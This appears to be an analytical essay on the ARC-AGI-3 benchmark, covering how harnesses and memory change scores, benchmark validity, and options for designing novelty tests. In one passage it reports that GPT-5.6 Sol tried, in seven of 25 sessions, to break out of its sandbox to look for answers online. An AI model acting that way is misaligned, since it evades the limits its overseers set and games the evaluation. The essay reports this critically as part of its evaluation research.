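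The provider adapter uses the memory features an AI company offers with its own models. It saves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form the testers can't read. When the history grows too long, the adapter replaces it with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

Astra scored much higher with this memory. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to save, most of the adapter's benefit must come from something else, perhaps a better record of the game or thinking that the model does in its visible replies.

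Letting the model remember was also cheaper, since at maximum effort the adapter run cost $17,332 and the standard run $26,098. Both were well above ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run. ARC Prize compared the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. According to TNW, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and were about 3.66 times as fast.

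TNW points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. The complaint is fair, but the headline goes too far in denying the model credit, because the score with the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

### Why ARC Prize first ruled out harnesses

At launch, ARC Prize tested every model through the same interface, with a short prompt and no tools. It wanted to treat a model like a person who knows nothing about the games beforehand, and it worried that more elaborate software would bring its author's knowledge into the test. To demonstrate the risk, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

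A harness can also help on games its author has never seen. Someone who has studied the public games may build in strategies that suit similar games, or choose tools that happen to help with them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the score would then partly measure the human intelligence that went into the harness.

To support this, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model run code to search the record of its moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that the success of such harnesses does not transfer to unseen games.

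That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The researchers had worked with three other games, so the harness carried over to one unseen game, TR87, and failed on another, BP35. Most people who tried BP35 also failed. The harness probably removed the difficulty of keeping track of a long history, but BP35 must have contained other obstacles.

ARC Prize now seems to accept the idea. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who co-wrote the Duke harness, and her co-authors won first place for papers in the 2026 contest. Their approach gives the model a complete history of its observations and actions, and code to search that history.

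### How the rules changed

ARC Prize made the first change, a small one, when it rewrote the prompt for its test of Opus 4.8 around the beginning of June. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, the new prompt explicitly invited the model to carry notes forward alongside its move. The launch prompt had told models that they would see their whole reply again on the next turn, but it had not suggested using the reply for notes. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% with the new prompt.

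OpenAI produced a bigger change by switching on two settings, saved reasoning and compaction. Its researchers could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8% on simple puzzle games. When they reran the 25 public games with both settings on, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

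OpenAI argues that the official harness tested Sol under conditions unlike those the model was built for. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and it runs ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, the same way. It recommends comparing models under the settings people use in practice. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and others can check it because the settings and the games are public.

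Chollet accepted much of the argument. The Decoder reports that he considered general settings fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and were open to every user of the company's interface. He saw "a potential parity issue" in letting companies use different settings but could accept that if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize began reporting scores from both harnesses with the Astra results in September, and it explains in its current policy that the two are used to answer different questions. It still withholds tools such as code execution by default. It never allows models to search the web, because a search could leak the hidden games.

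### What more elaborate harnesses add

ARC Prize keeps a separate community leaderboard for other harnesses, where people report their own scores on the public games. An early entry suggested that memory and tools would not be enough for a high score. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* reports that OpenClaw, an agent program that ARC Prize had adapted to play the games with memory and code execution, scored 5.2% in May.

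Two months later, the Schema harness did far better. It has a model identify the objects in a game, write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 98.98% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat inflated because, when a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

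Jeremy Berman, whose earlier system had done well on ARC-AGI-2, tried giving the model less guidance. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that he ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, with a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. He wrote no code for solving the games and did not tell the model to build any particular tool. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games. It wrote 269 programs, including code to interpret the grid in all 25 games, search functions for 23 and working simulators for nine.

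Berman then ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with the same setup, which gives four results for one model on one set of games.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | What it provides | Score on the public games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, July | Recent moves and the model's notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Saved reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, as Berman used it | A computer on which to write and run programs | 73.7% |
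| Schema | A procedure for learning each game and planning | 95.35% |

The runs used different reasoning settings, so the table gives only a rough idea of how much each addition helped. It does show that a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" means very little unless the harness is named. The model still matters. Opus 5 beat Sol by more than 22 points with almost the same setup, and Sol took about three times as many moves. In seven of the 25 sessions, Sol also tried to break out of its sandbox and look for answers online. Berman had cut off internet access. Otherwise, some of Sol's score might have come from other people's solutions.

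凤凰网 compares Opus 5's 96.2% with its official 30.2% and attributes the gain to the computer. But one score comes from public games and the other from hidden ones, and it is unclear which set is harder. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current policy is that they are harder than the semi-private ones and should produce lower scores. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description better.

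Systems in the 2026 contest played hidden games offline, so they could not use a commercial model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which also uses hidden games. It had nine hours on one graphics processor. Its open model tests a guess about a game with a short batch of moves, then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which it can reread after its context has filled up. The system does not train on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in its files and its current context.

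Adding components did not always help. ARC Prize describes an earlier prize-winning entry whose best run had all its extra components switched off. Its author had also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly.

### Where the developer ends and the system begins

One can apply Chollet's developer-aware standard to a harness by checking whether anyone put answers or methods meant for this test into the weights, the prompt, the code or anything else that existed before the first move.

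General memory, such as a compaction feature, is acceptable in a test of generalisation because it contains nothing about a hidden game until the model starts to play, and everything it holds afterwards comes from the model's own moves. The people in ARC Prize's trials also kept their memories from one move to the next. ARC Prize justified the bare interface by comparing the model to a person who walks into the test centre, but that comparison supports letting the model remember.

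Chollet's formula supports the same view. It counts a lesson again each time a system has to relearn it, so it would rate a model that has to rediscover the grey wall at every move as a less efficient learner. It seems wrong to count that inefficiency against the model when the test software has erased what the model worked out.

Test-specific advice does not meet the standard. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This usefully demonstrates that one agent can teach another, but a game is no longer new to a player that has read its manual, so the score mainly shows that the player can follow the manual.

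Schema is a harder case. Its authors did not supply the rules of any particular game, and the rules of a hidden game would be new to everyone involved. But they knew what kind of game to expect and worked out in advance how a player should go about learning one, which is what ARC Prize built the benchmark to test. A high score on hidden games would show that the model and Schema together can learn new games, but the authors would deserve some of the credit. It would be weaker evidence that the model could work out for itself how to handle an unfamiliar situation of another kind.

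Opus 5 complicates this, because it wrote simulators and search programs without anyone suggesting them. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted something similar, that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' models, as when researchers' experiments with chains of thought led to o1. It may seem odd to count a method as the developer's help when it is in a harness but as the model's own ability when it is in the weights, and the developer-aware standard makes no such distinction. It accepts a habit of writing programs to understand a problem if the habit came from general work, but treats it as preparation if somebody developed it for these games.

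It is hard to check why somebody developed a feature. OpenAI was already using saved reasoning and compaction in its products when it tried them on ARC-AGI-3. Now that ARC Prize publishes adapter scores, companies have a reason to tune their memory features on similar games, and outsiders would struggle to tell if they did. The standard harness gives companies less room to do this, but it also ranks models partly by how well they take notes under an artificial restriction.

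The adapter score is therefore the better measure of how well an available AI system learns a new game, though it reflects the model and its memory together. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but it is not an upper limit on what a model can do.

### What Astra's efficiency shows

With the adapter at maximum effort, on 96% of the levels Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished them. Exploratory moves count as actions, so Astra can't have succeeded by trying everything. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. This is strong evidence that the system can work out new rules from a few observations.

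ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not regard Astra as AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

The score counts actions but not reasoning, so a model can compare any number of plans before each move, and a run with few actions can still be expensive. The run that used the fewest actions cost about $315 for each of the 55 games. The human testers, who played about nine games per session, earned at most about $21 per game.

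The action count also can't show how much Astra knew about such games beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* treats training on large numbers of generated lookalike games as a way of targeting the test. A model trained this way might recognise a familiar mechanic after two or three moves and get the same low count as a model that worked it out for the first time. Keeping the test games secret does not remove this doubt, because those games could still be known unknowns.

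There is some evidence that Opus 5 had such preparation, though none of it concerns Astra. The Decoder describes Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored about twenty times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 but improved far less on Witness, where it was level with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by exploring. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type but accepts that his benchmark can't identify what data Anthropic used.

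Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, and that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. He is right, and two puzzles are too few to settle the question. It would be more informative to run the same comparison on Astra with many games, made by designers who had no part in ARC-AGI-3 and graded by how much their mechanics differ from those of existing games. If Astra's advantage over first-time human players shrank steadily as the games became less familiar, practice on similar games would explain much of its efficiency.

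## Whether success on novel puzzles predicts ability elsewhere

Even if GPT-6 Astra learned every ARC-AGI-3 game from scratch, it would still be unclear what else the model could do. This is a question about the test's validity, meaning whether it measures what its designers say it measures and whether its scores predict performance elsewhere. Suppose a delivery company hires drivers by their marks on a map-reading quiz. The quiz may be hard to cheat on, and every examiner may give the same marks, but it is no use if high scorers deliver parcels no better than low scorers.

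Chollet modelled ARC on human intelligence tests, and its format resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test from the 1930s. Such tests have limited predictive power even for people, and Roitblat notes that they predict children's later grades only weakly. Chollet had no evidence in 2019 that ARC scores predicted anything, but few benchmark designers have much more evidence for their own tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only about half of which offered any evidence of validity.

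### What later statistics show

The closest study to the one Chollet wanted is *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but had no score for about three-quarters of the model-benchmark pairs. They found that they could predict most of a model's scores from two numbers, which they could estimate from a few known scores. The best five benchmarks for this were two tests of expert-level questions, a broad knowledge test, a programming contest and ARC-AGI-1. With those five, the typical error in predicting a model's other scores was 3.93 points.

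ARC-AGI-1 therefore provides some information about performance on other tests. But a cheaper set of five benchmarks that excluded it predicted scores with a typical error of only 4.55 points, so other benchmarks can largely replace it. Also, the study predicted benchmark scores, whereas Chollet wanted to know about success on real tasks.

Correlations between benchmarks can also mislead because newer AI models do better than older ones on nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among primary-school children because both increase with age, but it predicts almost nothing among children of the same age. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank models in the same order. It warns that a wide spread of model release dates inflates such figures.

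Zhu tried to remove this effect from the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common, and adjusting for release date lowered its share by 14.9 points. Progress over time therefore explains part of the agreement between benchmarks, but much of it remains after the adjustment.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for such a general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or developers may be working separately on many abilities because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, high ARC scores will correlate with programming ability only while developers keep improving both. Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic's Claude models were better at operating computers,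 and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level would predict, which fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

Epoch AI suggests testing the explanations with an unusual benchmark that developers have not prepared for. ARC-AGI-3 was a good candidate when it came out, and its results fit the second explanation better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well on ARC-AGI-2 but very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so even two tests from the same designers can give very different results.

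### Whether ARC scores signalled wider changes

The ARC Prize Foundation makes a historical case for its tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark at the time that showed precisely when leading AI systems began to reason about new problems. The paper also argues that progress on ARC-AGI-2 corroborated the improvement in reasoning that made coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex useful.

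ARC-AGI-1 has a good record of predicting ability elsewhere. Scores barely moved for four years while language models improved enormously in other ways, then jumped with the preview of o3. On the day of the announcement, Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024). This was a good prediction, since reasoning models went on to transform programming and mathematics.

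Another test had shown the change before ARC-AGI-1 did. In September 2024, three months before the o3 result, OpenAI reported that a preview version of o1 solved about 45% of the problems in that year's AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o. When ARC Prize tested the same preview model that month, it scored 21% on the public puzzles, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. But ARC-AGI-1 added a reason to think the improvement was real. Contest problems often resemble published ones, so a sceptic could have attributed the AIME result to familiarity. That was harder to argue about hidden puzzles that each had their own rule.

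The case that ARC-AGI-2 predicts ability elsewhere is weaker. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, a month before ARC-AGI-2 existed, and o3 did very badly on the new puzzles that spring, so companies were selling coding agents before the scores began to rise. Coding agents and ARC-AGI-2 scores both improved over the following year, but so did nearly everything else about AI models, which makes their shared improvement weak evidence of a link. Comparing models released at about the same time would provide better evidence. If those with higher ARC-AGI-2 scores were also better coding agents than their other benchmark results predicted, the test would be measuring something useful that other tests missed.

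### The same answer by different methods

An old puzzle that Roitblat discusses shows why success on a test need not reveal the method behind it. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might reach the same answer by noticing that each domino must cover one dark and one light square, while the missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

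Both methods give the right answer for this board, so a correct answer can't show which one a solver has. On a much larger board, the search would have to start again and might never finish, while the colour argument would work at once.

A tester can avoid this problem by also using the larger board. A varied set of hidden tasks has a similar effect, since a method that works on only one puzzle will fail on the others. ARC-AGI-3 also records every move and the reasoning the model shows, so researchers can examine the method directly. The objection is strong against drawing conclusions from one success, but it weakens as the tasks become more varied.

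### Puzzles that a solver can check

Variety within ARC may not be enough, because all the static puzzles have the same structure. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 paper that argues o3 is not AGI, points out that a solver can test any proposed rule on the examples before answering, so it can try a huge number of combinations of simple operations, most of them bad, until one fits. The paper estimates that o3's best score cost about $3,460 per puzzle and attributes the score to this kind of search.

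Most real problems don't allow repeated trial and error. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on an unfamiliar coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try a thousand ways round a hazard. A robot could practise in a simulation, but only if somebody already knew enough about the situation to build one. The paper adds that ARC's format helps the solver, which always knows that it is looking for a simple rule that transforms grids. Outside a test, deciding what kind of problem one has is often harder than solving it. Roitblat gives the example of climate change, where people have to decide whether to remove carbon from the air, emit less of it or build flood barriers before they can look for the best way to do it.

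Chollet's defenders can reply that there are far too many combinations for a search to try them all, so a system that finds the right one must be good at proposing likely candidates. That is part of what people mean by insight. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the skill would carry over to problems where candidates can't be checked.

ARC-AGI-3 is less open to the objection, because a player starts with no examples and no stated goal, and every trial move counts against it. ARC Prize reports that Astra with the provider adapter used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Some models search inside simulators they have written, but they first have to work out which rules to put in the simulator.

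ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it treats the games as something a future AGI should be able to solve. On this view, a low score counts against a claim of general intelligence, and a high score only removes that objection.

The 2025 paper proposes a test in ten unknown worlds, which would cover far more kinds of problem than ARC does. An agent might have to build a shelter on a simulated Mars, make a chemical on a gas planet in four dimensions, and predict how a new product will sell. But nobody has built the test, and people could not take part in some of its worlds, so it would lose the comparison with human learners that makes ARC scores easy to interpret.

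### Rules the designers did not intend

A solver can also find a rule that fits the examples but is not the one the designer intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this by asking models to state their rules for puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles in ARC's format, each built around a basic idea such as inside and outside.

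In one puzzle, the solver must return the middle colour of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the colours that appeared least often, sorted their code numbers and returned the second smallest. This rule gives the right answer for the row 2, 5, 8, because each colour appears once and 5 is both the second smallest number and the middle colour. For the row 5, 2, 8, the rule still gives 5, but the middle colour is 2.

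With the puzzles written as numbers, o3 solved about 76%, slightly more than the 73% people solved. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct answers, compared with about 7% for people. Models may not describe their own methods accurately, so the researchers compared the stated rules with the answers, which matched in over 90% of the cases they examined.

The comparison with people is uncertain because another 19% of their correct answers came with rules that were missing or too vague to classify. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, people's share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, which gave them no reason to sort colours by number.

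The models' scores fell sharply when they received the puzzles as images. Without tools, o3 at medium effort solved 77.1% of the puzzles presented as numbers but 5.6% of those presented as images. With tools, it solved 29.2% of the image versions but stated the intended rule for 40%, so its score in this format understated how often it identified the rule. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the related point that two tasks can look alike but differ in their demands on visual search, working memory or familiarity with the format.

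Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested newer models in a way that relies less on human judgement. For each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle, a model had to do five things with the rule:

- write it as a program
- say which of five new examples followed it
- make up an example of its own
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Five leading models solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them. They passed all five tests on 1% to 8% of 50 newly written puzzles.

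Those last figures are less bad than they sound. A solver with an independent 50% chance of passing each test would pass all five on only about 3% of puzzles. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and no group of ordinary people took the five tests for comparison. A more worrying result is that models often contradicted a rule they had already written correctly as a program, which someone who understood the rule would rarely do.

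One can reply that a machine need not think like a person, and Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar patterns can be valuable in science. For Chollet's purpose, it matters whether the machine's rule keeps working. High scores on hidden test grids limit how often a model can be using a shortcut that fails elsewhere, because many such shortcuts would give the wrong answer on those grids too. But a single test grid is a weak check, and more grids per rule would make it stronger.

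### A solved conjecture and a score of 7.8%

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, yet the model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, concerns networks of points and links that stay in one piece if any single link is cut. It states that every such network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because every edge borders two faces. The difficulty is settling the question for all such networks.

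One reading is that ARC-AGI-3 had detected a missing ability. A mathematician starts with the definitions, the statement to prove and the rules of valid argument, whereas a player of these games has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize studied 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that one common failure was to identify an action's effect correctly but misunderstand the game as a whole. This supports the reading, although neither model was Sol and both played in the restrictive standard setup.

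OpenAI thinks the setup hid an ability the model already had. Sol did much better once it could keep its reasoning between moves, as we would expect if that were true. OpenAI also points out that Sol, running in Codex, beat a randomised challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the game is a sequel and people have written a great deal about the original.

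Proving theorems and exploring games may be largely separate abilities. In people they usually go together, and a leading mathematician who could not learn a simple puzzle game would be very unusual. But a developer can train a model heavily on mathematics without improving how it explores.

The setup explains much of the low score but probably not all of it, since Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester with its memory restored. Either way, it would have been wrong to conclude from the 7.8% score that Sol could not do original mathematics.

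### What new mathematics shows about novelty

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 is even stronger evidence of original work. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Nobody had proved it before, so the training data could not have contained a proof. Roitblat had argued in 2025 that such models could report insights that people had already published but could not solve insight problems with no known answer. That claim is now very hard to maintain, at least for mathematics.

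The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new, but proving theorems was a familiar kind of task. ARC-AGI-3 tests nearly the opposite, with games that have unfamiliar rules but are easy to solve once the player understands those rules. The games are therefore better evidence than the proof of how a system copes when it doesn't know what the task is, though the proof better shows how far it can go in a field it knows.

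A famous proof also gives no success rate, because a list of solved problems, unlike a benchmark, leaves out the problems that models tried and failed to solve. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the result is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together.

By November the contrast between mathematics and the games had mostly disappeared, because Claude Fable 5.2 did well on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month as the proof. The timing could mean that one underlying ability had improved or that developers had worked on both.

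### Paid work and human abilities

Which of these results matters most depends on what one means by AGI. Besides ARC Prize's definition, based on learning efficiency, and the economic one, a third defines AGI as a system that matches an educated adult across a range of mental abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform educated adults on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim is true if AGI means performance on tasks, false if it means efficient learning or a full set of human abilities, and undecided if it means replacing human labour.

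The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures paid work fairly directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index is much closer to what an employer wants to know than any puzzle score. But developers can train models on similar projects, so the index can't show whether an agent could learn an unfamiliar job.

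It is also unclear how far tests of paid work measure a separate ability. Zhu found that four benchmarks of professional and agent work did not form a statistical group of their own. Using several factors predicted their scores slightly better than using one general factor, but the advantage depended on the prediction method and also appeared for the other benchmarks.

Testing a system on a range of human abilities shows where it is weak. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) analyses a set of tests by Hendrycks and colleagues that divides human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and memory. GPT-4 averaged 27% and GPT-5 averaged 58%, but these averages don't show that GPT-5 got zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth would average 90%, but might be unable to keep a job.

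Fourati therefore prefers a stricter average that penalises weak abilities, which reduces GPT-5's score to 24%. Fourati supports this by noting that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But a share of puzzles solved and a share of adult ability are on different scales, so similar percentages for one model are very weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the stricter average ranked many models in the same order as ARC.

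A deeper problem with test batteries is that psychologists chose these ten abilities by studying how people's scores vary together, and the abilities that matter separately in a machine may not be the ones that differ between people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten standard benchmarks. The paper gives this as a reason to test basic abilities separately, which seems sensible, but it leaves open which abilities to test.

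| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | How few actions a system needs to learn unfamiliar rules and goals | Expert knowledge, open-ended goals and useful work |
| Remote Labor Index | How often an agent's work matches a paid professional's | Whether the agent could learn a job unlike those it trained for |
| Battery of human abilities | Which abilities are weak or missing | Whether human categories suit machines |
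| Open problems in mathematics | Whether a system can find answers that nobody had | How often it fails, and how it does without exact checks |

Results from the autumn of 2026 show why one measure can't substitute for another. The best ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were both close to perfect, but Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, half of Fable 5.2's score, according to Anthropic. Fable 5.2 did score well ahead of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but two models are far too few to show that scores with that harness predict success at paid work.

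## Designing other evaluations in light of the critique

No single score can replace the others, so a test designer has to start from the system's purpose. A postal service that wants a machine to read handwritten postcodes needs a skill test, because the job is fixed and the service can photograph thousands of envelopes in its own sorting offices and withhold some from the developer.

A company that wants an AI agent to write code in its own internal programming language needs a novelty test. Because the language isn't public, the agent will have to learn it as it works, and a high score in Python is weak evidence that it can. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) compared six coding agents on both kinds of test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to well-known Python projects, the agents scored between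 73.0% and 79.6%. On four obscure languages, their averages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were less than two points apart on the Python repairs but had the best and worst scores on the obscure languages.

A company that relied on the Python test would have had little reason to prefer GPT-5.4. Still, the obscure languages are only stand-ins for a company's in-house language, and their inventors made them awkward on purpose. A company designs its language for convenience, so the gap between agents might be smaller in practice.

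### Options for test designers

| Design option | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | Developers can't train on the exact tasks | Developers can practise on similar tasks, and outsiders can't inspect the test |
| Newly written questions | Older training data can't contain the answers | The type of question may be familiar |
| Generated tasks | Fresh tasks cost almost nothing | Developers can copy the generator |
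| Hidden families of tasks | Developers know the format but not the rules | People have to invent each family |
| Limits on practice | Systems can't gain skill by endless trial and error | The limit doesn't cover practice before the test |
| Reports of cost and training exposure | Readers can see what went into a score | Outsiders can only estimate exposure |
| First-attempt human baselines | People and systems both start new to the task | People may know similar tasks |

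In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model rebuild 100 popular phone and computer games in a simple form, with people playing each one and asking for corrections. The team published ten games and kept the other 90 as a secret test set. Developers can't train on the private versions, but every original is a hit with at least 10,000 reviews, so a developer could have a model rebuild the same hits and train on those versions.

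LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems from programming contests, so testers can use ones that appeared after a model's training. But these are still contest problems in a familiar language. Kimi K2.5 scored 83.9% on version 6 and GPT-5.4 scored 84.1%, so their scores also didn't reflect the difference between them on unfamiliar languages. Each batch of problems stays new only until developers collect data for their next models.

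A program can generate new tasks much faster than people can write them. RosettaBench's *Measuring learning, not memorisation* (2026) takes 150 contest problems and creates a separate language for each by replacing 196 Python words and symbols with invented ones. "Print", for example, becomes "kroumspor". The model gets six example programs with their Python versions, then must solve the problem in the new vocabulary. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95% in Python and 88% in the invented languages, while GPT-5.4 fell from 75% to 29.3%. However, only the vocabulary is new, and a developer could use the same method to produce unlimited training material.

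RosettaBench calls the points a model loses from its Python score its "learning tax", which is a poor measure of learning. Gemma 3 27B had the third-lowest tax, 28.7 points, because it scored only 32% in Python and could lose at most 32 points. It kept about a tenth of its Python score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 40.3 points but kept more than half of its score, so the share kept is a fairer comparison.

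*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is one example of an evaluation that uses hidden families of tasks. It has 20 text games whose rules the player has to discover. Some rules contradict common sense. In one game, the player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. Agents get five attempts at each game, or ten at the hardest ones, and are allowed to remember earlier attempts.

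Their results show why testers should look at improvement as well as the best score. When the testers erased Kimi K3's memory after every attempt, it averaged 31.9 points, but its best attempts averaged 54.7 because its scores varied between attempts. Its scores improved by only 0.3 points from the early attempts to the late ones, compared with 16.9 points when it kept complete records of its earlier play. A run without memory therefore shows how much of a good result comes from learning during the test.

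A limit on practice works best when testers also measure what a system knew beforehand. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) translated HumanEval, a Python programming test, into Cangjie, a language that Huawei released in June 2024. In the main condition, an agent could consult the manual and run code, but had at most 15 turns per problem.

| Model | Score without manual or compiler | Score with both | Gain as a share of the problems first missed |
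|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 63.2% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 73.5% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 81.9% | 67% |

Claude had the highest final score but also a large head start, probably because its training data contained more Cangjie. The last column suggests that the three models learned about equally well during the test.

Developers rarely disclose their training data, so testers have to estimate what models have seen. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted public code repositories by language and found 684,596 labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. The best models solved all 80 benchmark problems in Python but at most 11.2% in any of five obscure languages. The counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, since most agents in the later study did much better in Whitespace than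 in Brainfuck, which has far more repositories.

Reporting what a run cost can also change how its result looks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's run on RosettaBench cost $21.26 and GPT-5.4's cost $1.71. Prices differ between companies, but some of Gemini's lead may have come from doing much more reasoning.

To get a first-attempt human baseline, Ying and colleagues had 106 people each play ten of their games once, for two minutes per game. The best of seven models, all from 2025, scored 8.5% of the human median. That figure is a geometric mean, which failures pull down sharply. The minimum score per game is 1, so a model that matched the median person on one game (100) and failed another (1) would score √(100 × 1), or 10, while the ordinary average would be about 50. The players may also have known the original games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reduces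 this problem by using more than 100 new board games, though many resemble tic-tac-toe or Connect 4.

The choice of people for a human baseline matters too. Li and colleagues conclude that top human players outperform the best agent on *Learn2Play Bench*, because the best person's peak scores averaged 84.3 and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 80.1. But they picked that person for having the highest peaks. The top three people averaged 79.1, and Opus 5.5 outscored the best person across all attempts, 61.0 to 53.5. A median would be a fairer baseline for a claim about people in general.

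### Hidden variants of a known game

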